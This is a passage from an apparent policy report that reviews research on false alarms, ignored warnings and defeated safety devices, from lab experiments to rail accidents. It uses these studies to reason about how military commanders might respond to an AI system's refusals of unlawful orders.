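In their other three experiments, Manzey and colleagues let students check whether a container was faulty by opening a menu, selecting the container and viewing an image that was always accurate. Checking took about eight seconds, during which students could not work on the arithmetic. The researchers expected students to check mainly when the alarm was right about half the time, and to keep ignoring it when it was nearly always wrong.

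The 80 students in this version checked far more than that. Even when 90% of alarms were false, checking was the most common response, and nobody ignored more than 90% of alarms. Among the 32 students whose alarms were false 90% or 70% of the time, only two ignored more than half of them in the later part of the session. The cry-wolf effect had almost disappeared, even though the alarm was as inaccurate as before.

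Students with the least reliable alarms made the best decisions. They handled 98% of alarms correctly when 10% were true, but only 82% when 70% were true, because more of them acted on the red light without checking when most alarms were true. The students seem to have been more willing to risk a needless response than a miss. Many accepted a 10% chance of reworking a good container when 90% of alarms were true, but few accepted a 10% chance of passing a faulty one when 10% were true. Both mistakes lost the same number of points, but the students were playing chemical plant operators and may have felt that a miss was worse.

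The checks took time from other work. In the three groups with the least reliable alarms, students completed about 60 supply orders on average, compared with about 75 when they had no way to check. Manzey and colleagues call this "over-checking", because much of the effort went into confirming that alarms were false.

The researchers then made each check harder. Another 60 students had to inspect both temperature and pressure, which took about 14 seconds. They checked slightly less often, but the pattern stayed the same, and only three ignored more than 80% of the alarms. A heavier workload had a larger effect. When a further 60 students also had to exchange coolant by opening and closing valves in the right order, the group of 12 with the least reliable alarms ignored most of them, and three of those students ignored more than 90%.

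| Conditions | Students | Most common response when 10% of alarms were true | Most common response when 70% were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| No way to check | 56 | Ignore the alarm | Act on it |
| Check of about 8 seconds | 80 | Check | Check |
| Check of about 14 seconds | 60 | Check | Check |
| Check available, extra task | 60 | Ignore the alarm | Act on it |

Checking was still the most common response among students with the extra task when 30% or 50% of alarms were true. But they saved effort at both extremes by dismissing alarms that were nearly always false and accepting those that were usually true without checking them. Manzey and colleagues note that in 2000 Bliss and Dunn had also found a stronger cry-wolf effect under heavy workload.

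These results support the argument in the last section that a commander should often have a refusal checked instead of accepting or overruling it. They also suggest that people will check, even when most checks turn out to be unnecessary, if checking is easy and they are not overloaded. A planning staff with a day to prepare a strike could meet both conditions. A crew deciding whether to fire at an incoming aircraft is more like the students who could not check or had too much else to do.

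The students also had an unusually good check, which gave a certain answer and had no time limit once they had started it. A commander who asks a military lawyer may get an uncertain answer, and the target may move in the meantime. Asking the same AI system to reconsider would be an even weaker check, because the system could repeat its mistake.

Manzey and colleagues make different recommendations for alarms that nobody can check. If most of the alarms are true, they would automate the response, since people will answer nearly all of them anyway. If most are false but a miss would be disastrous, they recommend either binding instructions to respond to every alarm or graded warnings that state how likely the danger is. Binding instructions take the decision away from people who might otherwise answer alarms only as often as they are true, or ignore them. In a headquarters, however, such a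 rule would turn every false objection from the AI into a halt, and the harm from these halts could make commanders want to remove the system.

### When an aid is worse than none

An aid can be so unreliable that people would do better without it. Reliability here means the share of all cases that the aid gets right, whether or not it sounds an alarm. Wickens and Dixon reviewed the experiments in 2007, and Wickens and Colcombe, who cite that review, put the threshold at about 75% reliability. An earlier title of the review referred to a possible "Magic Number 7 (to the Minus 1)", apparently meaning 0.7, so a threshold between 70% and 75% is a fair reading.

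The results of Dixon and colleagues fit this threshold only in part. Both of their imperfect aids were 60% reliable, but the kind of error also affected how well students detected failures. Students whose aid was prone to false alarms did worse than students with no aid, with a d′ of 2.04 compared with 3.03. Students whose aid missed failures had a d′ of 2.61, which was not significantly different from having no aid.

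People do not always abandon an aid that falls below the threshold. According to Wickens and Colcombe, they may keep depending on it even when they would perform better by ignoring it. This failure is the opposite of the cry-wolf effect. A tired staff might keep deferring to a poor AI system because that is easier than examining each order.

The 75% threshold is also hard to apply to rare events. The AI system in the invented headquarters makes the right decision on about 98% of orders, well above the threshold, yet only 4% of its refusals are correct. A system that never refused anything would be right on 99.9% of orders and would prevent nothing. In the experiments, dangers were common enough for overall reliability to be informative about the alarm.

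### Alarms with an understandable cause

In a 2007 study by Lees and Lee, drivers lost trust in a collision warning after inexplicable alarms, but not after unnecessary alarms that they could understand. For example, if the car ahead brakes and then turns off the road, the driver doesn't need the warning but can see what set it off. Inexplicable alarms also did more harm to drivers' willingness to comply with later warnings.

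An understandable alarm, called a nuisance alarm here, shows the driver that the detector works, while an inexplicable one suggests that the detector might sound at any time for any reason. Counting both as errors would hide this difference, which affects how people respond to the next warning.

Breznitz had already tried to restore the credibility of warnings by explaining to people why earlier alarms had been false. The UCL Warning Research Centre's briefing on public warnings, *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023), similarly advises that openness from agencies can reduce scepticism and increase trust in both the message and its source. However, people have to believe an agency's explanation, whereas the driver sees the cause of the alarm directly when the other car brakes.

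If an AI system gives reasons for its objection, the staff can recognise and correct a cause such as the outdated hospital map in the last section's example. A message stating only that the order violates policy doesn't help them judge the next objection. Reasons are most useful when the staff can check them against something outside the system. A fluent explanation that nobody can check could be convincing but wrong, and people who later discovered the error might trust the system less than if it had given no reason.

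### How well the experiments represent military command

Most of the participants were students, and many of the groups were small. Dixon and colleagues had eight people per group before they dropped one, and Manzey and colleagues had between about 10 and 16. Groups this small can reveal large effects, such as the sharp drop in the cry-wolf effect when students could check, but they are much less useful for showing that an effect is absent. The chemical plant experiments found no clear influence of false alarms on reliance, but this is therefore weak evidence for Meyer's view. The studies with pilots and student pilots are closer to military work and also found lower compliance when false alarms increased. Professionals may still behave differently, since some air traffic controllers did not show a cry-wolf effect despite frequent false alerts.

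The stakes were also low, since a student who passed a faulty container lost two points. This could bias the results in either direction. People might take more care with an objection if ignoring it could kill someone, but they might also be quicker to overrule it if heeding it could get their own soldiers killed. Students also earned points for catching faults, whereas a commander may gain little personally from heeding a correct objection.

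Dangers were far more common in these experiments than in life. The gauge in the study by Dixon and colleagues failed in half of the trials, and in most conditions over half of the aircraft on Wickens and Colcombe's display were on a conflicting course. In the chemical plant study, even the group with the rarest faults saw about five faults per 100 containers. The predictive value of 4% in the invented headquarters is below 10%, the lowest that Manzey and colleagues tested. If the trend continues below 10%, people who cannot check refusals would ignore them even more often than the students ignored alarms. But nobody can infer from these data how long a staff would keep checking refusals if 96% of the checks found nothing wrong with the order.

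The students also learned about their alarms unusually fast. Those in the chemical plant experiment practised on 100 containers, heard a buzzer after each mistake, and then received the true error figures. Commanders would meet refusals one at a time over months. If they overrule one and carry out the strike, they may never find out whether the system was right. Two commanders with the same system could therefore form opposite opinions of it.

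The most important difference between these alarms and AI refusals is that the alarms did not block anything. The warning was a light, a tone or a few spoken words, and participants could ignore it without permission. The results therefore apply more directly to objections than to refusals. Neither Dixon and colleagues nor Manzey and colleagues gave participants a switch to turn the alarm off, so a student who had ignored 50 red lights still saw the next one and could respond to it. The experiments show that people stop responding to unreliable warnings, especially when they are busy and cannot check them, but they do not measure how many would have disabled the device if they could.

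## Field measurements of ignored warnings and disabled devices

Unlike the students in the experiments, air traffic controllers, doctors, drivers and factory workers face real dangers, and many can disable a device that interferes with their work. Researchers have measured how often they disable devices and how often they stop responding to warnings. The results differ so much between settings that the rate of false alarms alone cannot explain them.

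### Air traffic controllers

Air traffic control software raises a conflict alert when it predicts that two aircraft will come too close together. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) expected to find the cry-wolf effect among US controllers because some people had partly blamed it for past collisions. For *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, they analysed radar tracks and alert records for 495 alerts at centres that handle aircraft en route between airports. They determined whether each alert was true, and whether and when a controller had changed an aircraft's path. About 45% of the alerts were false, with a range of 28% to 58%.

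Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but false alerts need no answer. The researchers found no evidence that controllers ignored true alerts or that they responded more slowly at those centres. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), a companion paper on five facilities, reported that aircraft lost their required separation no more often where false alerts were more common.

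The controllers often changed an aircraft's path before the alert sounded. They watch the traffic constantly, so they usually already know about a conflict and can tell whether an alert is right. Students in the first chemical plant experiment could judge an alarm only by how accurate it had been before.

The exceptions support this explanation. Wickens and colleagues found that when the paths of two aircraft made a conflict hard to visualise, controllers relied more on the alerting system but complied with it less. They seem to have waited for the system to alert them to the conflict, and then been less ready to act on the alert. A commander who has studied the target and talked to a lawyer is like a controller with a clear view of the traffic, and can probably cope with many false objections. But a commander who uses AI because nobody has time to study each target would be more vulnerable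 to the cry-wolf effect.

The US alerts may also have been too accurate to cause much of a cry-wolf effect. At the top of the range, 58% of alerts were false, but people in the experiments by Getty and colleagues still mostly responded at once at that rate. Five facilities are too few to reveal a modest difference between good and bad ones.

Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated higher nuisance rates, at 62% for en route conflict alerts and 91% for warnings that an aircraft was too low. They based these estimates partly on whether and when controllers responded, so they might have counted a true alert as a nuisance if a controller ignored it. This makes the figures a poor test of the cry-wolf effect.

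The worst record comes from West Africa. Diack, Blundell and Li, in *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, had three experienced controllers review all 315 conflict alerts that one system issued over 11 months. Only two were true. In 229 cases, the software had mistaken one aircraft for two because the aircraft's radar and broadcast positions did not match. Another 29 alerts involved no aircraft.

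When Diack and colleagues surveyed 26 controllers, 19 said they analysed each alert before acknowledging it, and seven said they simply suppressed the alerts because there were so many. The 19 may have exaggerated, since a supervisor would want to hear that they checked. Still, their answers resemble the behaviour of the students who kept checking a very inaccurate alarm when they had the means. No incident followed in those 11 months, perhaps because other, more accurate alerts warned the controllers of conflicts earlier. The seven who suppressed the alerts would also have missed the two true ones if they had been on duty.

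In the invented headquarters, 4% of refusals were correct. That rate is much closer to the West African system's, where fewer than 1% of alerts were true, than to the American system's.

### Drug alerts in hospitals

Prescribing software warns doctors when they order two drugs that may interact dangerously. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of these alerts and estimated that clinicians override about 80% of them. The rate in individual studies ranged from 55% to 96%.

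Many overrides are correct, so these figures are weaker evidence of a cry-wolf effect than they look. A patient may have taken both drugs safely for years, or the doctor may plan blood tests that would reveal a problem in time. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share of alerts overridden inappropriately ranged from 3% to over 90%. Researchers measured alert fatigue in different ways, and only five of the 44 studies looked at what happened to patients.

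A doctor can override an alert and still follow its advice. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts. But in 33% of the overrides they gave the reason "Will Monitor as Recommended", and in another 27% they said they would adjust the dose as recommended. If they meant it, doctors followed the software's advice in some form after about 63% of all alerts, including the 8% they did not override. But they may have clicked whichever reason closed the window fastest. O'Sullivan and colleagues say that common reasons such as "Will monitor" reveal little about alert fatigue.

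Telling good overrides from bad ones requires reviewing individual cases. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reports such a review for primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, which had already screened out many unimportant alerts. Clinicians there accepted 40% of the alerts. The researchers examined eight overrides by each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates and judged 68% of these 496 overrides appropriate. The other 158 put patients at greater risk of conditions such as a sharp fall in blood pressure or damage to the heart.

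So even the clinicians who overrode the most alerts were right to do so about two-thirds of the time. But a commander who overrode every refusal in the invented headquarters would be wrong far less often, about 4% of the time.

An armed force that recorded only how often its commanders overrode an AI system could not tell whether a commander who overrode 80% of its refusals was correcting a bad system or ignoring a good one. The force would need independent lawyers to review a sample of the overrides, as the Harvard researchers did with doctors. A menu of standard reasons would not be enough, because "legal review complete" could become as routine an answer as "Will monitor".

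### Tornado warnings

About three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms. Researchers disagree about whether this costs lives.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared casualties from 1986 to 2004 across parts of the United States with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings with no tornado). Their statistical model allowed for other influences, such as the tornado's strength and how far ahead the warning came. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, they estimated that a similar tornado would kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more.

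In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed more than 4,000 adults in 12 southeastern states in 2016 and matched them with their counties' warning records for the previous five years. Respondents from counties with more false alarms were no less likely to say they had taken action after a tornado warning, such as sheltering or collecting supplies.

On average, about 87% of the warnings in the respondents' counties had been false, but respondents put the figure at 39%, and their guesses were unrelated to the local record. Those who believed that false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to report taking action, which Lim and colleagues call counterintuitive. One possible explanation is that people who worry about tornadoes follow the warnings closely and so notice more of the false ones.

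Many respondents also said they felt relief and gratitude when no tornado came, and 58% agreed that a false alarm made them more likely to listen to later warnings and follow directions. A commander whose AI system wrongly stops a strike would have little reason to be grateful, because the error blocks something the commander wanted to achieve, whereas a family that shelters unnecessarily loses only an hour.

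The two findings may be compatible, because they concern different outcomes. More than half of respondents said that after a false alarm they would look for more information before deciding whether to act on a warning. Someone who did this and then went to the basement would count in the survey as having acted, but might get there too late. The survey also depended on memory, and people may remember themselves as more careful than they were. Simmons and Sutter measured deaths, which are much harder to misreport, but they did not observe what people did. Areas with many false alarms may have other problems that their model missed.

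Other evidence is mixed too. Lim and colleagues cite a 2015 survey by Trainor and colleagues in which people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves, although they did not know their county's false-alarm ratio either. Lim and colleagues' own estimates make a large effect on reported action unlikely. By the usual 95% standard, a one-standard-deviation rise in the false-alarm ratio could have lowered the odds of reported action by about 8% at most. False alarms probably do some harm, but how much is uncertain.

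The disagreement affects where forecasters should set their threshold for issuing a warning. Lim and colleagues advise forecasters to issue a warning when they are unsure. Simmons and Sutter estimate that false alarms and warning lead times affect casualties about equally, and conclude that the National Weather Service could not save lives by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes. The designer of an AI system that objects to orders must make the same tradeoff with much less data.

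### Air-raid alerts in Ukraine

People can become less responsive to warnings even when their own lives are at risk. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the Ukrainian government coordinated the development of a phone app that warned of air raids. In *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023) used location data from 17 million devices to compare how far people moved in the minutes before and after more than 3,000 of these alerts between March and September 2022.

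At first, people moved quickly when an alert sounded, apparently to reach shelter. In July to September, they responded much less. The researchers estimate that the alerts prevented casualties equal to 35% to 45% of the number recorded. If people had kept responding as they did in the first months, they might have avoided 8% to 15% of the recorded casualties.

Van Dijcke and colleagues tested several explanations for the decline:

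- People might have been going down to basements instead of travelling to a shelter. But the phones' altitude readings, which fell after alerts in the early months, barely changed after later ones.
- They might have been staying at home, with at least two walls between themselves and the street. But the response fell just as much among people who were away from home or already on the move.
- They might have learned that many alerts were false. But the response fell about as much in places with few recent false alarms as in places with many.
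- They might have been worn out by the alerts. The response did fall more where people had recently spent longer under alert, and the researchers conclude that fatigue was the main cause.

The test for false alarms compared places above and below the median rate of local false alarms over the previous days, so it could have missed an effect that was similar everywhere. If Ukrainians knew as little about their local rate as the tornado respondents did, they may have judged the alerts by what they heard from friends or saw on the news. Learning from false alarms could then have weakened the response everywhere at once. The evidence for fatigue also has a weakness, because places with long alerts differed from other places in other ways too.

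If fatigue was the main cause, however, better accuracy alone would not keep people responsive. An AI system that attached a legal caution to every order could tire out a staff even if every caution was sound. Its designers would have to limit how often it objected as well as how often it was wrong.

People also responded more when the danger felt closer. The response was about 50% larger when the government had also issued a nationwide warning based on credible intelligence, as it did around Independence Day. Within the same alert region, people 275 kilometres further from the front responded about half as much, even though the threshold for an alert was the same. A commander reading an AI system's objection is more like the people far from the front, because the danger is to others, and so may also respond less.

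### Machine guards in German factories

Workers can't simply ignore an interlocked guard, as people could the warnings described so far, but some of them defeat it.

*Bypassing and Defeating Protective Devices of Machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) reported on a German project that collected 940 questionnaires from safety specialists. The specialists estimated that workers had permanently defeated 14% of protective devices in metalworking companies and temporarily defeated another 23%. These figures are the specialists' impressions, and nobody inspected a random sample of machines. But the specialists visited or worked in such factories, and they had no obvious reason to make their own field look worse.

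Inspectors also examined 202 cases of tampering in detail and included the views of the operators. They found several reasons for it:

- Workers often could not see the process properly with the safeguard in place.
- Defeating the safeguard let them work faster.
- In many cases nobody punished them for it.
- Some machines had operating modes that workers could not use at all without tampering.

Operators also rated the added danger much lower than the inspectors did. According to a press release from DGUV, the German Social Accident Insurance, the great majority of the machines were recent models, so old equipment was not the main problem. DGUV also reported that some suppliers described how to defeat the safeguards and provided the tools.

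When asked which kinds of work required tampering, 423 specialists named troubleshooting on the machine and 372 named setting it up, but only 143 named automatic running. The designers had provided for the machine's main job, automatic running, but neglected tasks such as troubleshooting and setup.

A military AI system could have the same gap. Staff officers planning an exercise may need to work out how an enemy would attack a hospital in order to defend it. If the AI refuses because the attack would be a war crime, the officers might switch to a model without restrictions. If they then kept using that model for real operations, a refusal in training that the designers had overlooked would have removed the safeguard against real orders to commit war crimes.

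DGUV repeated the survey between 2020 and 2022 with 839 respondents. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* (2024) reports their estimate that workers had defeated safeguards on 27% of machines, including 10% permanently. Most respondents thought the practice had declined over the past decade. However, the earlier survey covered metalworking, and respondents in woodworking and metalworking now put the figure at about 40%. The organisers also recruited people through trade fairs, magazines and social media, so the two surveys cannot establish a trend.

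About 45% of respondents said that workers frequently or permanently defeated movable guards, such as interlocked doors. Only 15% said the same of devices such as light barriers, which stop the machine when a person reaches into the beam. DGUV explains that workers generally find these devices less of a hindrance. Both types of safeguard can stop a machine, so workers do not object equally to every safeguard that can do so.

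Managers often knew what was going on. About half of the respondents reported a case in which a superior knew that someone had defeated a safeguard. Companies where managers tolerated the practice had worse figures on every measure:

| | Managers tolerated it | Managers did not tolerate it |
|---|---|---|
| Machines with safeguards defeated, permanently or temporarily | 33% | 22.9% |
| Machines with safeguards permanently defeated | 10.9% | 5.7% |
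| Companies where this had caused an accident | 36.8% | 17.9% |

Tolerance may not cause the whole difference, since a company under pressure to meet production targets might both overlook tampering and have more accidents for other reasons. Even in the stricter companies, workers had defeated safeguards on nearly a quarter of machines.

Strict supervision would be harder to arrange for an AI system that refuses orders. A factory manager can forbid workers to bypass a machine's safety guard, but a military commander may be both frustrated by the refusal and in charge of the staff who could switch the system off. Supervision would have to come from a higher headquarters or from lawyers outside the chain of command.

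Permanently disabling a safety guard also endangers people who don't know it is disabled. The same would happen if one shift disabled an AI system's refusals and the next shift took the lack of a refusal to mean that an order was lawful. Relying on the system would then be worse than having none.

### Lane-departure warnings

Measurement is simpler in cars, because an observer can check whether a system is on. A lane-departure warning sounds or vibrates when a car drifts over a lane marking. In an early count described by Automotive Fleet, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, examined 184 Hondas at two dealerships in Virginia. Drivers had turned off the lane-departure warning in two-thirds of the cars, but only one driver had turned off the forward-collision warning, which the same cars also had.

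This comparison is unusually informative because the drivers and the cars were the same for both systems. The drivers rejected only one of the two warnings, so they did not dislike warnings in general. Many drivers find lane-departure alarms annoying and unwarranted. For example, a driver who deliberately crosses a line to avoid a pothole gets a nuisance alarm. But the count did not include how often each warning had sounded, so it can't show whether the number of alarms or their quality made the difference.

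IIHS's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* reported that 51% of the 983 vehicles in a later count had their lane systems switched on. Systems with vibrating warnings were on more often (54%) than systems with audible warnings (46%).

The newest figures are much better. Among nearly 2,400 vehicles at dealerships around Washington, D.C., 87% had lane-departure systems switched on, according to IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention*. IIHS says carmakers have largely solved the problem of annoying alerts. The underlying study, *Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention* (Cox, Reagan and Cicchino, 2025), recorded only systems that keep their last setting when the driver restarts the car. Including systems that turn themselves back on would have made drivers look more accepting than they were.

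Carmakers also made the systems harder to turn off. AASHTO Journal's *IIHS Study* notes that drivers were more likely to leave a system on if turning it off required a settings menu instead of a button. Some of the improvement could therefore come from drivers who still dislike the warnings but can't be bothered to find the menu. They may ignore the warnings, but their systems would still be counted as on. The rate also varied between manufacturers, from 56% to 99% in slides by Wakeman (2025), so system design probably matters a good deal.

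In the earlier count, systems that only warned were the least likely to be on. Drivers more often left on the systems that steered the car back into its lane, which goes against the idea that people resent a machine more when it intervenes. These systems correct a mistake without stopping the journey, and a driver can overpower them by turning the wheel. An AI system that suggested a lawful alternative, such as a smaller weapon or a later time, might similarly annoy commanders less than one that only objected.

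### Two blocks that disappeared

The counts above cover individuals who defeated or switched off their own devices. A legislature in one other case and a manufacturer in another withdrew the block for everyone.

For the 1974 model year, US regulators required most new cars to have a starter interlock, which kept the engine from starting until the people in the front seats had fastened their seat belts. The seat sensor could register a dog or a bag of groceries as a passenger, and the driver then had to fasten that seat's belt to start the car. Some owners left the belts permanently fastened and sat on them, and others disconnected the wiring. More people wore belts in these cars than in earlier models, but the public was furious. In October 1974, about a year after the cars went on sale, Congress barred regulators from requiring the interlock.

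The Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974, which barred regulators from requiring the interlock, also barred them from requiring a seat-belt buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds. Anger at the interlock therefore weakened a warning that had never stopped anyone from driving. Drivers who had accepted the interlock lost it too. A defence minister who heard commanders' complaints about false refusals might likewise remove the system's ability to object as well as its ability to refuse.

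For years, software from the Chinese company DJI, the world's largest maker of consumer drones, stopped its drones from flying near airports and other sensitive sites. Even pilots who had the regulator's permission to fly there had to ask DJI to unlock the area. In January 2025, DJI replaced these blocks in the United States with warnings that pilots can dismiss. DJI argued that the operator bears final responsibility for a flight, and US law did not require the company to block anyone. It announced the change days after a drone hit a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles.

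In this report's terms, DJI turned refusals into objections. Its reasoning would appeal to an AI company with a military customer, because a commander also bears legal responsibility and may hold a clearance that the software doesn't recognise. The change ended false refusals for pilots with permission, but it also stopped blocking careless pilots, including those who never thought to check whether they were allowed to fly.

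### Why the causes remain uncertain

Several of these studies involve real danger and a known number of cases, which the laboratory studies lacked. But none randomly assigned different false-alarm rates to similar people, and the centres, counties and companies with the most false alarms or the most tampering also differed in other ways. The Ukrainian data come closest to an experiment. Civilians could not foresee the exact minute of an alert, so it is fairly certain that the alerts caused them to move. The data do not show why they moved less in August than in March, because the war had changed in the meantime.

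These cases may also be unrepresentative. Dealerships see cars whose owners bring them in for service, and those owners may be more careful than average. The seat-belt interlock and DJI's zones are well known because people complained about them. Nobody campaigns against the interlock that keeps a microwave oven from running with its door open, since hardly anyone wants to run it that way. We therefore can't estimate from two withdrawn blocks how likely the next one is to be withdrawn. Whether commanders accept an AI's refusals may depend on whether the refusals block only what almost no commander would want to do, as the microwave's interlock does, or stop ordinary work every day, as the seat-belt interlock did.

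A count of individual overrides and disabled systems can also miss the most complete form of disabling, which is to leave the device out altogether. Inspections of cars built after the 1974 law would not have found disconnected starter interlocks, because manufacturers no longer had to install them. If the Pentagon obtains a model that refuses less often, as the documents described earlier indicate it has sought, its commanders may never need to switch refusals off. A low rate of disabling would then not show whether commanders had accepted the refusals.

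## Accident investigations in aviation and rail

The counts in the last section show how many people disable safety devices, but seldom what happened afterwards. Crash investigators use recorders, wreckage and witnesses to establish what a device did and what people had done to it. In the six cases below, from 1987 to 2015, a safety device failed to protect people because someone had interfered with it, it had lost power, or nobody could pick out its warnings. Only two of the six have a documented history of false or nuisance alarms.

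### A whistle wrapped in tape

On 4 January 1987, three coupled freight locomotives ran past a stop signal at Chase, Maryland, and into the path of an Amtrak passenger train travelling at over 120 mph. The collision killed the passenger train's driver and 15 passengers, and injured 174 others. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States. The NTSB's *Rear-end Collision of Amtrak Passenger Train 94, the Colonial* (1988) describes what investigators found in the cab of the leading locomotive, which belonged to the railway company Conrail.

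A display in the cab repeated the trackside signals. When it changed to a more restrictive signal, a shrill whistle sounded unless the driver pressed and released a pedal. The whistle was only a warning and could not apply the brakes. Someone had wrapped it tightly in duct tape. Investigators could not hear it over the idling engine of a neighbouring locomotive, but once they slit the tape, it sounded at its normal 95 to 105 decibels.

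The whistle should have alerted the crew twice before the stop signal, first nearly two miles away and again less than a mile away. The driver should have begun slowing to 30 mph at the first point, but he continued at about 60 mph and braked too late. The NTSB thought that if he didn't know about the tape, he might have been relying on the whistle to alert him to signal changes.

Investigators could not establish who applied the tape or when. The crew had time to apply it, but six other crews had run the same locomotives from Chicago, and the last documented test of the equipment was nearly three weeks old. The motive is also unknown. The NTSB noted that the whistle could be irritating because it had to be louder than the engine. That complaint is about noise rather than accuracy, since the whistle was meant to sound only when a driver had failed to acknowledge a signal.

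After the accident, federal inspectors reportedly found six to eight other taped whistles on Conrail locomotives, and a Conrail superintendent recalled six to ten cases in which someone had removed the whistle. Conrail had about 1,300 locomotives with this equipment, but we don't know how many the inspectors examined, so we can't calculate a rate of tampering.

The NTSB had seen the same thing in Wyoming in 1979, when a brakeman muted a warning whistle with a rag. A later crew took over the locomotive, passed a restrictive signal and hit another train, killing two crew members. The NTSB then recommended that the Union Pacific railway add an interlock that would brake the train automatically if the driver did not acknowledge a signal, and the railway did so.

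Conrail had not added an automatic brake. The NTSB named two probable causes of the Chase collision: the driver was impaired by marijuana, and not every train using the line had automatic safety devices. It listed the muted whistle only as a contributing factor. An impaired driver might not have responded to the whistle in time, but an automatic brake would not have depended on his response.

### Wootton Bassett: bypassing an interlock

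On 7 March 2015, the steam locomotive Tangmere passed a red signal at Wootton Bassett Junction in Wiltshire while pulling 13 coaches of passengers on a charter trip. British trains already had automatic braking, but the crew had bypassed it. Another passenger train had crossed the junction about 44 seconds earlier. Nobody was hurt. *Signal passed at danger on approach to Wootton Bassett Junction, Wiltshire* (2016), by the Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), reconstructs the sequence almost second by second.

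Tangmere had two safety systems. The Automatic Warning System sounded a horn when the train approached a restrictive signal or certain speed limits. The driver had 2.7 seconds to press a button, or the system would apply the brakes for about a minute. The Train Protection and Warning System applied the brakes if the train passed a red signal or approached one too fast. If either system applied the brakes, the rules required the driver to stop the train and contact the signaller.

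Opening a valve near the cab floor prevented both systems from applying the brakes. The crew were allowed to open it in a few situations, such as when another locomotive had to tow Tangmere. The lights and horn still worked normally with the valve open, so the systems still appeared to be protecting the train.

The events took about two minutes:

1. At about 17:24, travelling at 59 mph, the train passed a magnet that set off a warning for a temporary speed limit of 85 mph. The train was already well below that limit, and its own maximum was 75 mph.
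2. The driver had his head out of the side window because steam and exhaust were obscuring his view. He took 4.1 seconds to press the button, and the system applied the brakes.
3. He indicated to the fireman, who stoked the boiler, that the brakes had come on. The fireman crossed the cab and opened the valve. About 12 seconds after the braking began, it ceased to have any effect. The train had lost 8 mph.
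4. During those 12 seconds, the horn sounded again, this time for a yellow signal, which meant that the next signal was red. The driver pressed the button within half a second. He thought that this warning was also about the speed limit, and he did not see the signal.
5. The valve stayed open. About 350 metres before the red signal, the protection system detected that the train was doing 53 mph at a point where anything over 45 mph should trigger the brakes. It commanded the brakes to apply, but nothing happened.
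6. The driver saw the red signal when he was at most about 230 metres away and braked fully. The train stopped about 550 metres beyond the signal, across the junction.

The first warning was a nuisance alarm, because the driver did not need to change his speed. The crew got past the braking that followed by opening a valve. But they left it open, which also disabled the protection against the red signal they reached just over a minute later. According to RAIB, neither man fully understood that the valve disabled both systems.

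RAIB also calculated that, with the valve closed, the train would still have passed the signal, by about 420 metres instead of 550, but would have stopped short of the line that the other passenger train had used. The interlock would therefore have made a collision between the two trains impossible.

#### Why the crew opened the valve

RAIB found that drivers on Tangmere often failed to acknowledge warnings in time because they couldn't hear the horn. It did not blame false alarms. The horn's specified loudness was 90 to 95 decibels, while noise in a steam locomotive's cab could reach 91. Industry guidance recommends that alarms be 15 to 25 decibels louder than their surroundings. Tangmere's horn was therefore too quiet for its cab, unlike the whistle at Chase, which was loud enough to be irritating. Engineers had fitted a flashing orange light to help, but a driver leaning out of the window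 might not see it, and it could blend in with the glow of the fire.

The crew also wanted to avoid a delay. A steam train takes a long time to get moving again, and the driver knew that stopping would probably hold up other trains. He also knew the rule. He had answered questions on it correctly in his last test, and he had attended the company's annual safety briefing two days before.

Crews on Tangmere had made a habit of bypassing automatic braking this way. Witnesses' estimates of how often they did it ranged from almost every journey to two or three times in several years. The company, West Coast Railways, could supply recorder data for only three earlier days on the main line. On two of those days, crews had used the valve this way while the train was in passenger service. They had also used it twice on the day of the incident, at walking pace in a depot in Bristol.

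The company had several ways to discover this, and none of them worked:

- Examiners were supposed to seal the valve, but most of the crew members RAIB asked had never seen a seal on it, and nobody recorded the seals' numbers.
- The recorder channel that monitored the valve had been broken for almost 11 months.
- The company did not routinely check recorder data.
- It had stopped sending an inspector on every steam journey, although witnesses thought crews were unlikely to misuse the valve in front of one.

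The rail regulator prosecuted the company after finding that it lacked the procedures, training and monitoring to stop staff from intentionally misusing the equipment (ORR, 2016). Seven months after Wootton Bassett, another of the company's firemen did something similar near Doncaster. While the driver was on the radio reporting an automatic brake application to the signaller, as the rules required, the fireman switched the safety unit off and on again, released the brakes and set the train moving. He told investigators that he knew he shouldn't have done it and had wanted to save time.

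#### How far the case resembles an AI refusal

Of the six cases, this is the closest to a commander getting around an AI system's refusal. Suppose that a planning system refuses a lawful order because a form is missing. The commander, in a hurry, tells a staff officer to switch to a version that does not refuse. Nobody switches back, so the next order, for a strike on a building full of civilians, goes through without a refusal. The delay from a refusal and the ease of switching versions are enough for this to happen, even if neither officer believes the system is usually wrong.

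The valve's design made matters worse in two ways. The valve stayed open until someone closed it, so a crew that wanted to cancel one brake application also disabled all the later ones. The lights and horn also still worked, so little in the cab reminded the crew that they had lost their protection. For a military AI, an override that applied to a single refusal and then expired would avoid the first problem.

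The standard for the warning system required designers to put the valve where the driver could not operate it from the driving position. But it was probably written without considering that a second person might open the valve for him, as the fireman did, believing he was following the driver's instructions. A rule that two people must agree before anyone disables an AI system's refusals would have the same weakness if the second person were the commander's subordinate.

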